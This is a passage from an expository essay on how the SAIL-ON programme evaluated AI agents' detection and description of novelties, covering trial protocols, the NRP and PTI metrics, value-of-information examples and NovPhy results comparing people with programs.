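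The hidden launcher explains every missile the jet has encountered on its usual approach. An evaluator who tests predictions only on that approach will find no mistakes, just as ordinary play in frictionless CartPole can't distinguish a weak push from doubled masses. The test has to include situations the agent did not use when it revised its model, such as an approach from the other side.

Chadwick and colleagues infer the quality of the AI's description from the mission's outcome. The AI scores 1 if it destroys the target without losses, 0.5 if it aborts without losses, and 0 if it loses an aircraft or runs out of time. They interpret 0.5 as meaning that the AI detected the novelty but characterised it only well enough to justify aborting. But the score measures whether the AI coped, and an AI can cope without understanding the novelty. An AI that aborted at every surprise would score 0.5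 without describing anything, and one whose normal route happened to avoid the launcher would score 1.

### What a description is worth

Decision theory can be used to measure how useful a description is. Suppose a robot meets an unfamiliar object that has a 0.8 probability of being harmless. Proceeding gains 10 if the object is harmless and loses 100 if it isn't, and stopping gains nothing. Without a description, proceeding is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$ on average, so the robot should stop.

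With a perfect description, the robot proceeds when the object is harmless and stops when it isn't, which is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. The value of the description is the difference between the two situations:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\max_a U(a,h)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_h\big[U(a,h)\big] = 8 - 0 = 8.$$

$h$ is what the object really is, $a$ is the robot's action and $U$ is the payoff. In the first term, the robot chooses $a$ after learning $h$, and in the second it chooses beforehand.

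If the same response is best in both cases, the description is worth nothing. Suppose proceeding still gained 2 when the object was harmful, perhaps because the object would only scratch the paint. The robot would then proceed whatever the description was.

Mistakes reduce the value of the descriptions by an amount that depends on their direction. Suppose two systems each describe 90% of objects correctly, so an answer key would score them the same. The first errs only by calling harmless objects dangerous. The robot then misses a gain of 10 on one object in ten, so the descriptions are worth 7. The second errs only by calling dangerous objects harmless. If the robot acts on its descriptions, the average result is $8 - 0.1 \times 100 = -2$, which is worse than always stopping. A robot given these error rates would ignore the second system, so its descriptions are worth 0.

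A description is also worth less when the robot has a better all-purpose response. If the robot can creep past the object, gaining 7 when the object is harmless and losing only 5 when it isn't, it averages 4.6 without a description. A perfect description then adds only 3.4. If waiting for the description loses more than 3.4, the robot should creep past without it.

### How SAIL-ON ran its trials

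The value calculation requires payoffs and probabilities that evaluators rarely have, so SAIL-ON measured task performance directly. After training, an agent began each trial with ordinary instances of a domain, such as normal games of Monopoly. The evaluators then introduced a novelty at a point unknown to the agent and kept it in place until the end of the trial. Holder and colleagues explain that, for comparison, a strong baseline agent with no means of handling novelty faced the same change. The evaluators repeated each trial many times, starting the novelty at different points.

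*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) proposed resetting the agent after every trial. Otherwise, the agent could recognise a novelty it had already met in the previous trial.

The firewall between evaluators and designers required software that could produce novelties the designers had not seen. Kejriwal and Thomas published an example generator with their Monopoly simulator but kept the one for evaluations private. The private generator held about 45 to 50 novelties, and they occasionally released a few after an evaluation so that teams could learn from them. They also trusted the teams not to detect novelties through quirks of the software.

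Some of the public novelties show how much detail a useful description needs. One stretches a square on the board so that it takes up several spaces. If it is a tax square, players will pay the tax more often and should save cash. If it is a property, they should try to buy it, even at a high price. "A square has become longer" accurately describes both changes, but the agent also needs to know the type of square to choose the right response.

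Another novelty adds dice. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll. Three or more dice make that impossible, so owning neighbouring properties becomes less profitable. The generator could also draw a new number of dice between three and five for each game. An agent that reported "there are four dice" after one game might be wrong in the next, because the correct description is the range.

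In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied the same protocol to software that recognises what someone is doing at home from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Their generator created novelties by altering real sensor recordings from four homes. In one novelty, visitors arrived; in another, all the sensors in a room stopped working; in a third, falling temperatures set off the motion sensors. The team that built the novelty-handling software learned what the novelties were only after the evaluation.

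By the end of SAIL-ON, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and the military domain. In the final phase, an agreed language made reports easier to score, but it could express only what the two sides had anticipated. It also made guessing easier. If the eight types were equally common, an agent that chose at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

### Measuring reaction and improvement

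SAIL-ON gave no credit for detection in a trial with an early false alarm. An agent can raise such alarms and still score high on ordinary accuracy. In Angry Birds tests by Pinto and colleagues, each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary games followed by 100 novel ones. For one novelty, an agent classified 93% of games correctly even though it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. An early alarm reduced its accuracy only slightly because most of the remaining games were novel.

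Two further metrics cover performance. Let $P_\alpha$ be the performance of the agent under test and $P_\beta$ that of the baseline. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the novelty with the baseline before it, and performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the novelty:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}.$$

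Suppose the baseline scores 0.80 before the novelty and 0.30 after it, and the agent scores 0.60 after it. NRP is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$, so the agent reaches three quarters of the baseline's normal performance. PTI is $0.60/0.90 \approx 0.67$. A PTI above 0.5 means the agent outperforms the baseline after the novelty.

Evaluators need both NRP and PTI because some novelties make the task harder for everyone. Pinto and colleagues call these novelties "hazards", and call novelties that raise the best possible score "bonuses". In one hazard, an agent had an NRP of only 0.12 but scored 0.74 over the last games on a measure equivalent to PTI. It did poorly by normal standards but far better than the baseline in the same conditions.

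That 0.12 comes from an older formula for NRP, which divides by the sum of the two performances. It would give 0.43 instead of 0.75 in the example above, so readers can't compare NRP figures from different papers without checking which formula each one uses. PTI has a different weakness, which is that an agent scoring 0.02 against the baseline's 0.01 also gets 0.67, even though both have practically failed.

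Neither metric shows why the agent did well. It may have described the novelty and changed its plan, or its strategy may have been one that the novelty didn't affect. SAIL-ON therefore calculated PTI separately for the first and last 10% of instances after the change. If the agent in the example starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.80 while the baseline stays at 0.30, its PTI rises from 0.50 to 0.73, which is evidence of adaptation. If the agent instead scores 0.60 throughout, its PTI stays at 0.67, and it may have been robust from the start or adapted almost immediately.

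One of the measures in *NovGrid* can separate these two explanations. It compares an agent that isn't allowed to adapt to the changed world with an agent acting at random there. If the agent that can't adapt does as well as the one that can, the description made no difference to performance.

### People and agents in NovPhy

*NovPhy* is designed to reduce the problem of robust agents. It has one Angry Birds novelty for each of the eight types and combines each with five kinds of task, such as rolling an object into a pig or making one fall on it. In all 40 combinations, the player has to deal with the novelty to win, and the solution differs from the one that worked before. This rules out harmless changes like the moderate gravity changes in CartPole. The generator also moves objects around and adds distractions, so a player can't repeat an earlier shot.

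The researchers tested 11 programs and 47 volunteers, none of whom were experienced players. The table shows the share of tasks passed towards the end of each trial, averaged over the five kinds of task.

| Type | Novelty | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Actions | A familiar updraught becomes stronger | 78% | 63% |
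| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left | 97% | 0% |
| Environment | Gravity pulls upwards | 92% | 3% |
| Goals | The updraught pushes objects down | 78% | 54% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 76% | 29% |

The programs had more practice than the people. People played four novel tasks per trial and were measured on the last two, while the programs played 40 and were measured on the last 20. The evaluators also told the seven learning programs when the novelty appeared. These programs date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap may not hold for current agents.

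The 3% for upward gravity came from a program that shot at random. The learning programs almost completely failed to cope with upward gravity or the moved slingshot, because they relied on an aiming tool built for normal conditions. Giving them the description "gravity now pulls upwards" would not have helped, since they had no way to change the tool. A planner like HYDRA's, which can change gravity in its model, could at least have tried to use that information.

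People correctly reported a novelty in 96% of trials, usually in the first task where it appeared. Datalab, the program with the best detection rate, reached about 45%. When the stronger updraught affected a simple direct shot, people who missed the change adapted as well as those who reported it, probably because the shot needed only a small correction. In three other combinations, players who took longer to notice tended to do worse. Slow detection may have held them back, or they may have been slower to notice because they were struggling for other reasons.

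The volunteers only had to indicate whether something was new. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether those who noticed the magnetic blocks, for example, understood that the blocks repel one another and attract other objects, or had just found a shot that worked.

### Why describing novelties may not have helped

Holder and colleagues concluded in 2025 that describing novelties did not significantly improve adaptation, although SAIL-ON's designers had expected descriptions to matter. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) notes that the programme expected its characterisation of novelty to improve in each phase.

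Holder and colleagues give no figures for this conclusion and do not describe the comparison behind it. It isn't clear whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test. None of the eight metrics they list measures characterisation, and in 2022 Pinto and colleagues had left such measures to future work. Holder and colleagues also acknowledge that the secrecy around the novelties makes SAIL-ON's results hard for reviewers to verify. Their conclusion carries some weight because they include the programme's manager and the leaders of two of its teams, but it is a summary judgement and can't show which descriptions failed to help, or why.

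It is also consistent with Loyall and colleagues' finding that Coltrane described novelties accurately in an external evaluation, because an accurate description doesn't necessarily change what the agent does.

One possible reason is that some agents are robust to novelty. Holder and colleagues report that some agents withstood novelties because their methods didn't depend on the details that changed, and that good performance did not directly depend on accurate detection. For example, in an independent SAIL-ON evaluation, the Monopoly agent from *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) detected only 32% of the hard representation novelties but won 81.6% of games, more than the 76.5% it won before any novelty. If the 32% is a share of equally long tournaments, the agent must have won at least 73% of games in the tournaments where it detected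 nothing, so it presumably didn't need a description there.

The reverse also occurred. The same agent detected 48% of the hard class novelties, against 24% for the best competing result, but won only 28.9% of games, against 43.2%. These figures concern detection, so they are only indirect evidence about descriptions, but they show that an agent that detects more changes does not necessarily cope with them better.

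The categories may also have been too coarse to guide a response, although no published test compares them with finer descriptions. An agent may already have planned with a more detailed internal description, in which case converting it into one of eight labels for the evaluators would add nothing.

Another possible reason is that agents had too few responses to choose from. NovPhy's results for the slingshot and gravity fit this explanation but don't test it, because its programs did not produce descriptions. Knowing the type of novelty also doesn't help an agent that always responds by retraining. OTACON, the smart-home system of Holder, Eaves and colleagues, estimates when the home changed and uses that estimate to trigger adaptation. It outperformed a leading activity-recognition method on all eight types of novelty. The date of the change is a small part of a description, but it may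 have been the most important part in that setting.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by running the same agent with no description, with its own description, and with the true description supplied by the evaluators. Suppose the agent scores 0.50 without a description and 0.52 with its own. If the true description raises the score to 0.70, the agent can use descriptions but isn't producing good ones. If the score stays at 0.52, the agent may need better ways to respond before better descriptions can help, or the novelties may not call for a different response. Repeating the test with the category alone and with the full rule would show how much the agent's score drops when it gets only the coarse label.

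### Descriptions for human operators

A description that is useless to an agent can still help a person who has more options. In the example with the unfamiliar object, a robot that can only stop gains nothing from knowing what the object is. If an operator can also order the robot to proceed, a perfect description is worth 8 to the operator.

There is little direct evidence that such descriptions improve operators' decisions. Chadwick and colleagues suggest their research could lead to AI that assists military personnel, but the AI in their simulated mission controls the jet completely, and they report no test with operators. Christensen and colleagues' harbour study tested the quality of the model's output, not whether reading a description would help someone taking over the boat steer it better. Parikh and Grauman did test how well people understood relative attributes, but their participants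 didn't have to respond to a hazard.

A direct test could give operators an alarm alone, an alarm with a category, or an alarm with a full description, then compare their decisions and how long they took. Time should be measured because a description that improves the decision may still arrive too late or take too long to read. Some of the descriptions should be wrong, since operators will see wrong ones in practice. Operators who act on descriptions from a system like the one that labels dangerous objects harmless will do worse than operators who get only the alarm and stop.
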